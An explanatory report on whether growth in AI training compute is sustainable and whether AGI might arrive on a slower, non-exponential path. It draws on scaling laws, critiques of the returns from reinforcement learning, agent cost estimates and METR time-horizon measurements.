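# Unsustainable AI scaling and non-exponential paths to AGI

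## What do the two claims say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at most cognitive work, such as writing, programming, analysis and planning. Many of the largest AI companies hope to build it within the next decade. They have got this far mostly by scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more computing power. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), estimates that since 2010 the computing power used to train a leading model has grown more than fourfold a year, while the model's size and the amount of training data have each grown around 2.5-fold a year.

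Two claims often come up when people ask how long AI scaling can continue. The unsustainability claim is that the growth in inputs behind current progress can't last. The slower-path claim is that AI can still reach AGI, but later, with capabilities improving more slowly than they have recently and perhaps not exponentially. A person can consistently hold both, because the first is about AI's inputs and the second is about its capabilities.

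### Inputs, outputs and measures

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During *training*, the model processes a large amount of data while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the model slightly better at some objective, such as predicting the next word of a text. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run AI, and researchers measure it in individual arithmetic operations. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

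Sources differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires it to equal or exceed human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires only that it match the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, describes AGI as able to complete tasks no matter how long they take people. Because of these differences, two forecasters could agree about every system built before 2040 and still give different dates for AGI.

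Money, compute, chips, electricity, data and researchers' time are inputs. The output is capability, or what AI can do. Researchers can't observe capability directly, so they rely on measures such as the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A time horizon means very little without that probability. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon on software tasks of 137 minutes at 50% but only 26 minutes at 80%, according to figures collected by Hobbs and colleagues.

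A *capability index* combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, into a single score. Any one benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, so the makers of an index link old benchmarks to new ones using models tested on both. Genewein and colleagues consider this technique, called benchmark stitching, a sound basis for extrapolation. The best-known capability index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI.

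The shape of the curve depends on the measure. A percentage score has to flatten as it nears 100, however good the models get, but a time horizon has no upper limit. The same models can gain a constant number of points per year on an index while their time horizon doubles every seven months. A claim that progress is exponential therefore needs to specify which measure is growing exponentially.

Exponential growth in the inputs also doesn't guarantee exponential growth in capability. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind estimate that *effective compute*, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware performance per dollar grows 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms add a factor of three (the product is 11.25, which they round down). If each further step in capability takes ten times the effective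 compute of the step before, capability rises by one step a year, which is linear progress. If capability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. They think the true relationship could be either of these or anything in between.

### The unsustainability claim

The economic form of the claim is about what developers can afford. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the cost of the compute used to train a leading model grew by a factor of 2.8 a year from 2015 to 2024, because training runs grew far faster than chips got cheaper. At that rate, the cost rises a thousandfold in under seven years. *What happens if we have another AI winter*, an essay that draws on Epoch AI's estimates, puts the largest technically feasible training run of 2030 at about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Beyond that point, it argues, training would need more than 40% of US electricity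 and a single run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Funding may run out before scaling reaches its physical limits. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the current pace will end in about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then, and that repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until about 2050. Scaling could also slow while investors still have confidence in AI. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors would rather fund a tenfold increase and see the returns before deciding whether to continue than commit to a thousandfold increase at once, and that larger projects take longer.

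The technical form is about what the compute achieves once it is paid for. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) extrapolates scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge and reasoning. On its curve, a score of 90% takes about 10²⁵ training operations, and 95% takes more than five times as many. The paper concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI. Its numbers are weak support for that, because treating 90% on the exam as a stand-in for AGI is very generous, and some of the flattening comes from the scale ending at 100. The paper also concedes that curves in AI have often flattened just before somebody found something new to scale.

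*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is a debate between a believer and a sceptic, and the sceptic makes a starker technical argument. The sceptic estimates that training an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations and 100,000 times more data than seems to exist. The sceptic adds that no one has shown a way for models to improve their underlying abilities by practising on problems of their own. This last point is out of date, because since 2024 developers have trained models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Hobbs and colleagues credit this with much of the progress that followed.

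The two forms are worth separating because enough revenue would refute the economic one, and better methods would refute the technical one. A model can also improve as predicted and still not be worth its cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-4.5's technical gains were in line with scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and compute. OpenAI discontinued the model anyway, apparently because the gains didn't justify the cost.

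### The slower-path claim

The mildest version of a slower path is still exponential, but with a longer doubling time. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive a rule that if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. A horizon that used to double every seven months would then double every fourteen. They apply the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. The rule assumes that compute for experiments limits the development of better methods, which excludes from the outset a take-off driven by AIs doing research.

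Other slower paths aren't exponential. Capability might rise by a fixed amount each year, or each doubling might take longer than the last. In Hobbs and colleagues' scenario of slowing progress, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, so a first doubling of seven months is followed by doublings of about nine, twelve and fifteen months. Capability then grows in proportion to roughly the 2.6th power of time. Such a curve falls further and further behind any exponential, but it has no ceiling and will pass any threshold if people keep going long enough.

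An S-curve starts out looking exponential, passes an inflection point where growth is fastest, and levels off at a ceiling. Whether it counts as a slower path to AGI depends on where the ceiling is.

### Four outcomes

That leaves four outcomes. In a *stall*, progress levels off before reaching AGI. On a *slower path*, it continues to AGI at a lower exponential rate or a non-exponential one. In a *continued exponential*, it keeps its recent doubling time. In an *acceleration*, the rate of progress itself rises, for instance because AI does more of the research that improves AI.

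The OECD's scenarios are nearly the same, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a historical precedent for each. Passenger aircraft speeds rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery slowed after the 1960s, when researchers had already found the easy ones. The computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades, and DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020.

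These scenarios don't go beyond 2030, though, so slow progress by then could be either the start of a plateau or part of a slower path to AGI. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has only three trajectories, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off, and the first covers both a stall and a slower path.

The unsustainability claim is compatible with any of the outcomes. Slower growth in compute would stall progress if current methods are close to their limit, and only slow it if they aren't. Progress could even accelerate if AI systems found better methods fast enough to make up for the slower growth in compute.

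A made-up example shows how much depends on details that are hard to observe. Suppose capability starts at 1 and AGI requires 100. On the S-curves, capability after *t* years is *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1) × 2⁻ᵗ), where *K* is the ceiling. Capability therefore doubles about once a year at first.

| Path | Capability after 3 years | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 8 | 6.6 years |
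| Doubles every two years | 2.8 | 13.3 years |
| First doubling takes a year, each later one 30% longer | about 5 | about 16 years |
| Adds 5 a year | 16 | about 20 years |
| S-curve, ceiling of 80 | 7.4 | never |
| S-curve, ceiling of 101 | 7.5 | 13.3 years |
| S-curve, ceiling of 1,000 | 7.9 | 6.8 years |
| First doubling takes a year, each later one 10% shorter | about 10 | 5 years |

After three years, the yearly doubling and all three S-curves stand between 7.4 and 8. Real measurements of AI are far too imprecise to separate them, but one of these paths reaches AGI in under seven years, one takes twice as long and one never reaches it. The path that adds 5 a year leads at the three-year point but takes the longest of those that reach AGI. The dispute is therefore about ceilings as well as speeds, and ceilings are hard to estimate from early data.

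In the last row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into ten years. Genewein and colleagues discuss this kind of growth, called hyperbolic, as a possible result of AI improving itself, but add that in finite systems friction usually turns such growth into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity. Even the more modest forecasts are very sensitive to the rate. Hobbs and colleagues use the same 10% for their accelerating scenario, in which AI matches human remote workers by 2030, and admit that the figure is fairly arbitrary. The scenario would arrive in 2027 at 30%, in 2034 at 3%, and in 2037 with no speed-up.

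### Who expects what

Few people argue for an outright stall, and some who seem to are making a different argument. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post by a computational neuroscientist, argues that limits on compute, algorithms, data and scientific discovery will make AI follow an S-curve. But it puts the ceiling at roughly the level of a very intelligent person who has all of human knowledge in their head. That is above the bar for AGI, so the post argues for a slower path to AGI and against runaway superintelligence. One commenter accepted the S-curve but expected it to level off far above human level.

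Patel comes closer to forecasting a stall, but only as the less likely case. In 2023 he gave a 70% chance of AGI by 2040 through scaling, better algorithms and better hardware, and a 30% chance that the sceptic is right and language models and anything like them won't get there. In the second case he still expected AGI, but expected it to take much longer and be much harder to reach, which would be a stall of one approach. The OECD group's stall scenario has time horizons levelling off at double their 2025 length. AI has already passed that level, so a stall could still come, but only at a higher one. Genewein and colleagues list among recent feats the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

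Whitfill and colleagues make the clearest case for a slower path, but their case depends on compute growth slowing. On the side of continued exponential growth, Epoch AI's *AI 2030* predicts that all the key trends, including compute, investment and data, will keep growing until 2030. These trends are inputs to AI development, and whether they will produce AGI by 2030 is a separate question. On acceleration, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* says it is likely that AI will take over a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours, and that this will shorten the wait for AI that can complete month-long tasks. The DeepMind group say only that nobody can rule out an acceleration. Hobbs and colleagues find all four of their scenarios plausible and decline to assign probabilities to them.

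Some people who think AGI may be very near also accept the unsustainability claim. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that investment and the research workforce will start to hit bottlenecks around 2030, so AI will probably either reach AGI by about then or slow down significantly. *The case for AGI by 2030* uses the same premise to call the next five years unusually crucial. A sceptic could accept that these bottlenecks are coming but conclude that the money will run out before AI reaches AGI. The two sides disagree about how far AI will have got by the time growth in these inputs slows.

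## Why does steady progress take ever more computing power?

A language model's errors fall predictably as the model, its training data and the computing power used to train it grow. This predictability is a large part of why companies have been willing to spend so much on scaling. But according to the formulas that predict the improvement, each equal improvement takes many times as much computing power as the one before.

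### The scaling law

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Researchers measure its error by the *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

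The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. *A*/*N*ᵃ is the extra loss from a finite model, and *B*/*D*ᵇ is the extra loss from finite data. The constants *A* and *B* set the size of these terms, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

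More compute can shrink only the last two terms, which make up the *reducible* error. Halving the model term takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters. Halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 11.9, times as much data. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so halving both terms takes 7.7 × 11.9, or roughly 90, times the compute. Halving the reducible error a second time brings the total to about 8,000 times the original compute, and a third halving brings it to more than 700,000 times.

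Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94, which is equivalent to giving the correct next token a probability of about 14%. With 90 times the compute, the loss would be 1.81 and the probability 16%. The limit set by *E* is 18%. However, predicting text slightly better can require understanding a good deal more, which the formula does not measure.

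### What became of the 2022 numbers

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected these numbers. They recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published graph and fitted the formula again. They got exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, which mean that a halving takes about 49 times the compute instead of 90. The original fitting program had stopped too early because the DeepMind team had averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up. The mistake also explains why the published formula disagreed with the team's other methods about the best use of compute. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other methods and the corrected formula give about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself.

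*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) splits model size into width and depth and finds that the error from each falls roughly in inverse proportion, while the error from limited data falls with an exponent of 0.34, close to a third. A model's parameters grow roughly with its depth times the square of its width, so halving the width and depth errors by doubling both takes about eight times the parameters. Halving the data error also takes about eight times the data. Because training compute grows roughly with parameters times data, halving all three errors takes about 64 times the computing power.

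The original formula treats the effects of model size and data as separate, although extra data helps a larger model more. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) adds one exponent that links the two, which cuts the error on predictions beyond the fitted range by a factor of 1.5 to 3. At the scale of today's largest models, the old and new formulas differ by a factor of 100 on the best ratio of data to parameters.

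Extrapolation is the weak point of all this work. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the 2022 formula describes its own data well but predicts less and less accurately as models get larger. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for alternative fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard one. When extended to 300 times the compute of the largest run, these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. If compute grows fourfold a year, that is a difference of two to three and a half years. Some of the spread comes from sloppy fitting, but on artificial data even two nearly perfect fits differed by a factor of 75. The evidence that compute requirements rise steeply is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular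 figure.

### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, that these returns are poor. He starts from OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, in which loss is inversely proportional to the 1/20th power of compute. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Computer scientists would rarely call a method tractable if the resources it needed rose that steeply. Ord adds that GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3, and that in any other field people would expect such an increase to bring a visible improvement.

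The million is too high because OpenAI's formula had no *E*. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that leaving it out makes the estimated exponents far too low. With the 2022 formula, going from 6 to 3 takes about 2,300 times the compute, though this is a rough comparison because the two teams used different text. Any power law with a constant added to it bends away from a straight line on a logarithmic graph as it nears the constant, so the bend Ord notices in the Chinchilla results need not mean even worse scaling, as he thinks it does. His 70-fold steps are close to the 90-fold rule, and each would have cut the reducible error nearly in half if every model had used its compute optimally.

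Ord's main point, that AI progress has been impressive per year but unimpressive per unit of compute, holds even with a smaller number. He still thinks the early believers in scaling were right to be excited, because companies could increase their spending thousands of times over and might gain the ability to replace more than half of human labour. Revenue could also grow faster than the technical measures. OpenAI has published graphs in which its compute and revenue both tripled each year. When a reader raised them in Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord replied that revenue was probably determining how much compute OpenAI could afford, rather than the other way round.

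### Reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is the trial-and-error training behind models that reason at length before they answer. Longer reasoning also takes more *inference* compute, the compute used each time the model runs.

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. With 100 times the inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times the RL compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, getting from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute, and the graph for o1's successor, o3, is roughly consistent with this. Ord also estimates how much RL would match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which he rounds here to a 100-fold increase in ordinary training compute. Earlier estimates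 equated this with 1,000 times the inference compute. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, so he estimates that it would take a million times the RL compute.

Ord attributes RL's early success to its low starting point. If RL adds 1% to the cost of training a model, doing ten times as much of it raises the total cost by only about 9%. The developer xAI suggested in July 2025 that RL for its Grok 4 model cost as much as the rest of training. From that point, ten times as much RL multiplies the total cost by 5.5. A further millionfold increase would take five years of the world's electricity production. Ord concluded in October 2025 that RL could be scaled up cheaply by perhaps one more factor of ten, and that developers may then have "lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence".

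Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that this is a lot to conclude from two graphs with no numbers on their horizontal axes. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost. In one comparison, at much smaller scale, a newer RL algorithm improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one. Because the slope is in an exponent, doubling OpenAI's slope would reduce Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100.

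Later results also make it hard to believe that more compute stopped producing more intelligence in late 2025. Genewein and colleagues list several from 2026, including a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, with draft patches. They also say today's frontier achievements are available only at steep cost, roughly as Ord would expect.

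### The cost of running agents

Ord also worries that the growth in time horizons partly reflects growth in spending on each task. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), he uses a METR graph to divide the cost of an AI reaching a given time horizon by the length of that horizon. He compares the resulting hourly cost with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. At their most economical, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3. Near the limit of their abilities, they cost far more. GPT-5 rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it fails half the time.

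If hourly costs keep rising with the horizon, AI will be able to do long tasks well before anyone can afford to use it for them. But Ord cautions that METR only estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, basing them on those of the expensive o1, and that the graph covers few models. He later called his findings weak evidence of a noisy trend.

His method probably overstates the costs too. METR's graph shows the most a model can spend on any one task, and a model's horizon depends partly on its successes on tasks much longer than that horizon. Dividing a budget big enough for a four-hour task by a two-hour horizon gives an hourly cost that the model may never incur on a two-hour task.

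High prices may not last long. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it could cost $500 two years later. In April 2025, a model needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. By December, a newer model needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI acknowledges that such comparisons may overstate the ability of small models, which tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use. Rising costs at the frontier would therefore mostly mean a delay between when AI can do a task and when it is worth using for that task.

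METR has since proposed an "expenditure horizon", which measures in dollars how cost-effective agents are at solving problems. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the early results from a contest to train a small language model quickly as underwhelming, but notes that newer models could produce different results.

### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given result, which partly offsets the growing demand for compute. Genewein and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year, which matches estimates for image recognition since 2012. They also cite similar or perhaps higher figures for language models, and a newer estimate of sixfold a year across many benchmarks. All of these estimates are uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a fivefold yearly gain when it uses Meta's first Llama models as its reference, with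 a 95% interval from two to ten. With the Llama 2 models, it reports a fourfold gain, with an interval from one (no progress) to ten.

Even the threefold estimate makes a big difference. If compute alone grows fourfold a year, a 90-fold increase takes more than three years. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, it takes less than two. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) makes the broader point that the compute in a scaling law is an abstraction, and the practical burden also depends on how efficiently developers can realise it.

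Ord argues that algorithmic progress helps less than it seems to, because it divides the compute needed by a constant without making the curve less steep. Anything that needed exponentially more compute before still does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that. Its experiments and extrapolations suggest that most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 came from two changes that save more compute the larger the model is. These were the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, and Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance between model size and data. Savings that grow with scale make the curve less steep. Hoffmann and colleagues had urged researchers to look for ways to do this, noting that theory for simpler cases suggests exponents of a half. If both exponents were a half, halving the error would take only 16 times the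 compute.

The same finding gives reason to doubt that algorithms will sustain progress when compute stops growing. If the savings only appear at larger scales, some of what looks like steady algorithmic progress is a by-product of growing compute and would slow when compute growth does. Genewein and colleagues instead attribute most of the gains to many small improvements. Testing whether the rate of algorithmic progress depends on scale could have helped to settle this, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to do so.

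### One trend, several curves

The computing requirements discussed so far are for reducing a model's error, and whether halving that error is a small or large gain depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains how the same improvement can produce a flattening curve, a straight line or an exponential.

Suppose a task consists of many steps, an AI fails at each step with the same small probability, and one failure ruins the task. The AI's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, as the reducible loss does, and compute grows exponentially, the horizon also grows exponentially. The table shows an imaginary AI that starts with a 1% error rate per step, using the 2022 figure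 for the compute each halving requires.

| Effective compute | Errors per step | "Nines" of reliability | Success on 10-step tasks | Success on 500-step tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.0 | 90.4% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 90 | 0.5% | 2.3 | 95.1% | 8% | 138 steps |
| about 8,000 | 0.25% | 2.6 | 97.5% | 29% | 277 steps |
| about 700,000 | 0.125% | 2.9 | 98.8% | 54% | 554 steps |

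This AI's progress appears to have nearly stopped on short tasks but to be accelerating on 500-step tasks. The number of nines (99% reliability is two nines, 99.9% is three) rises by equal amounts, and the time horizon doubles each time. Capability indices resemble the column of nines because they tend to rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so an index can climb steadily while time horizons grow exponentially.

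The example is too simple to use as a forecast. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, the horizon in the table doubles every two years, but METR measured a doubling time of seven months. Real agents have evidently improved in ways the loss formula leaves out, perhaps including the ability to notice and fix their own mistakes.

Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers to show that neither kind of measure is the correct one. One engineer checks the AI's code every few hours and wants fewer errors in each batch, so each new model matters less as the errors run out. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and keeps benefiting from new models. In chess, too, a program's strength can keep rising with compute for many orders of magnitude, but its win rate against the human world champion reached its limit long ago, and a cheap phone is now enough to reach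 that limit.

People disagree about whether exponential growth in compute produces linear or exponential progress partly because they measure progress differently. If AGI means reaching a fixed standard on a fixed set of tasks, a flattening score may only mean that AI is close to that standard. If AGI means completing projects of any length, a measure with no upper limit is more relevant.

### Do diminishing returns mean a stall?

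A power law has diminishing returns from the start. Returns were already diminishing when GPT-3 replaced GPT-2, so diminishing returns alone are not a sign that progress is about to stop. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a note on the website of the essayist Gwern Branwen, proposes reserving the phrase for results worse than the known power laws predict, which would be evidence of a stall.

The scaling laws imply that, if methods stay the same, steady improvement needs exponentially growing compute. How much progress slows when that growth ends depends on what else is still improving. With Genewein and colleagues' growth rates and the 2022 exponents, the reducible error halves in just under two years. If spending on hardware stopped growing, but chips kept providing 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year and algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient, a halving would take three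 years, which is slower but far from a stall. If algorithmic progress stopped as well, a halving would take eleven years, which would feel like a stall even though AI had hit no ceiling. The sceptic's case therefore depends heavily on how much algorithmic progress would continue if compute growth slowed.

In the discussion thread, Ord expects the boost that scaling gives to AI progress to roughly halve, with appreciable slowing from 2027 rather than in 2026, but he doesn't predict a stall. He is neutral on whether the scaling laws will continue to hold, and accepts that new kinds of scaling might keep replacing old ones, so that a series of S-curves adds up to a long upward trend.

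The formula contains one hard limit, *E*, but it limits only text prediction. Models trained by RL can find solutions that no one has written down, so a model could stop getting better at prediction and still get better at mathematics or programming. No one knows what loss, if any, corresponds to AGI. Scaling laws give a rough estimate of the compute each step takes, but anyone predicting a stall must also estimate how many steps are left.

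## Has measured progress slowed so far?

Improvement on METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, has sped up since 2023. The measure mostly covers software tasks whose results a program can check, so it is weaker evidence about work that depends on judgement. The size of the speed-up is also uncertain, because by early 2026 the best models could do nearly everything in METR's test.

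### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times and relies on an expert's estimate. An AI agent then attempts each task about six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

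For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve that turns the length of a task into a probability of success:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the task's length in minutes. A more able AI has a higher *α*, and *β* sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The probability is 50% where the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes. GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons (137 and 26 minutes) imply a *β* of about 0.58. On this curve, GPT-5 has a 24% chance of success on a task four times as long as its 50% horizon.

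METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the exponential growth it found was not assumed in those estimates.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The two hours are what a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project would need, and someone who knew it well would need less time. The 50% success rate applies to tasks of that length as a group, not to each task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third,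 and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seven months to under four

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the time horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the test, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

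| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 170 | since 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days |
| Original 170 | since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 days |
| Original 170 | since 2024 | 109 days | not given |
| Revised 228 | since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
| Revised 228 | since 2024 | 89 days | not given |

Some of the faster trend comes from the choice of tasks. METR's revision of its task set cut the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. But the doubling time also gets shorter on the original tasks alone when the early models are left out, so the revision doesn't explain all of the speedup. The figures for models since 2024 show the fastest growth but are the least reliable,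 because they are based on the fewest models over the shortest period.

The revised test soon became too easy. To find the point where an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the AI fails, and it was running out of them. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and was using estimates for the rest. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. In March, it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% reduction equals about six weeks of progress.

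The statistical noise is a much bigger problem than that mistake. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and calls the test nearly saturated. METR's David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

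METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

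A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, within the January interval of 107 to 161 days, so the November result is consistent with an unchanged pace since 2023 and gives no sign of a slowdown. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Doubling every seven months from there would have given a horizon of about 17 hours a year later. A 40-hour work week is more than twice that, although METR measured the two models on different sets of tasks.

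### A sigmoid fitted to the same data

METR's early data can also support a very different forecast. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid, or S-curve, to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, so on this fit, growth had already been slowing for eight months when the paper was published.

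Ge and colleagues also propose a second model, in which a horizon is the product of the base model's abilities and a multiplier for reasoning. Developers began to train reasoning explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Each component follows its own sigmoid, with an inflection point in November 2024 for base abilities and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, progress looked exponential because reasoning began to improve quickly just as gains from bigger models and more data were flattening.

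They back this up with a theorem about products of sigmoids. Let σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and let

*f*(*x*) = σ(*x* − *α*) × σ(*x* − 2*α*) × … × σ(*x* − *kα*)

where *x* is time, *k* is the number of component technologies, and *α*, which must be at least 2, is the time between their inflection points. (This *α* has nothing to do with the one in METR's curve.) They prove that *f* at first grows in proportion to e^(*kx*). After the last inflection, at *kα*, it stays between a quarter and 1. In between it is roughly exp(−(*α*/2)(*k* − *x*/*α*)²), which still rises, but at a rate that falls steadily to zero.

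With three components, *f* grows roughly as e^(3*x*) until the first passes its inflection point, then as e^(2*x*), then as eˣ, and then hardly at all unless a fourth is added. The rate falls at each step because a technology contributes little more to the product's growth once it matures.

Ge and colleagues compare how well five curves fit the horizons. They don't state the unit of the errors, but it must be squared minutes, since the longest horizon in the data is under three hours. The last column shows the square root of each error, which is the typical error in minutes.

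| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

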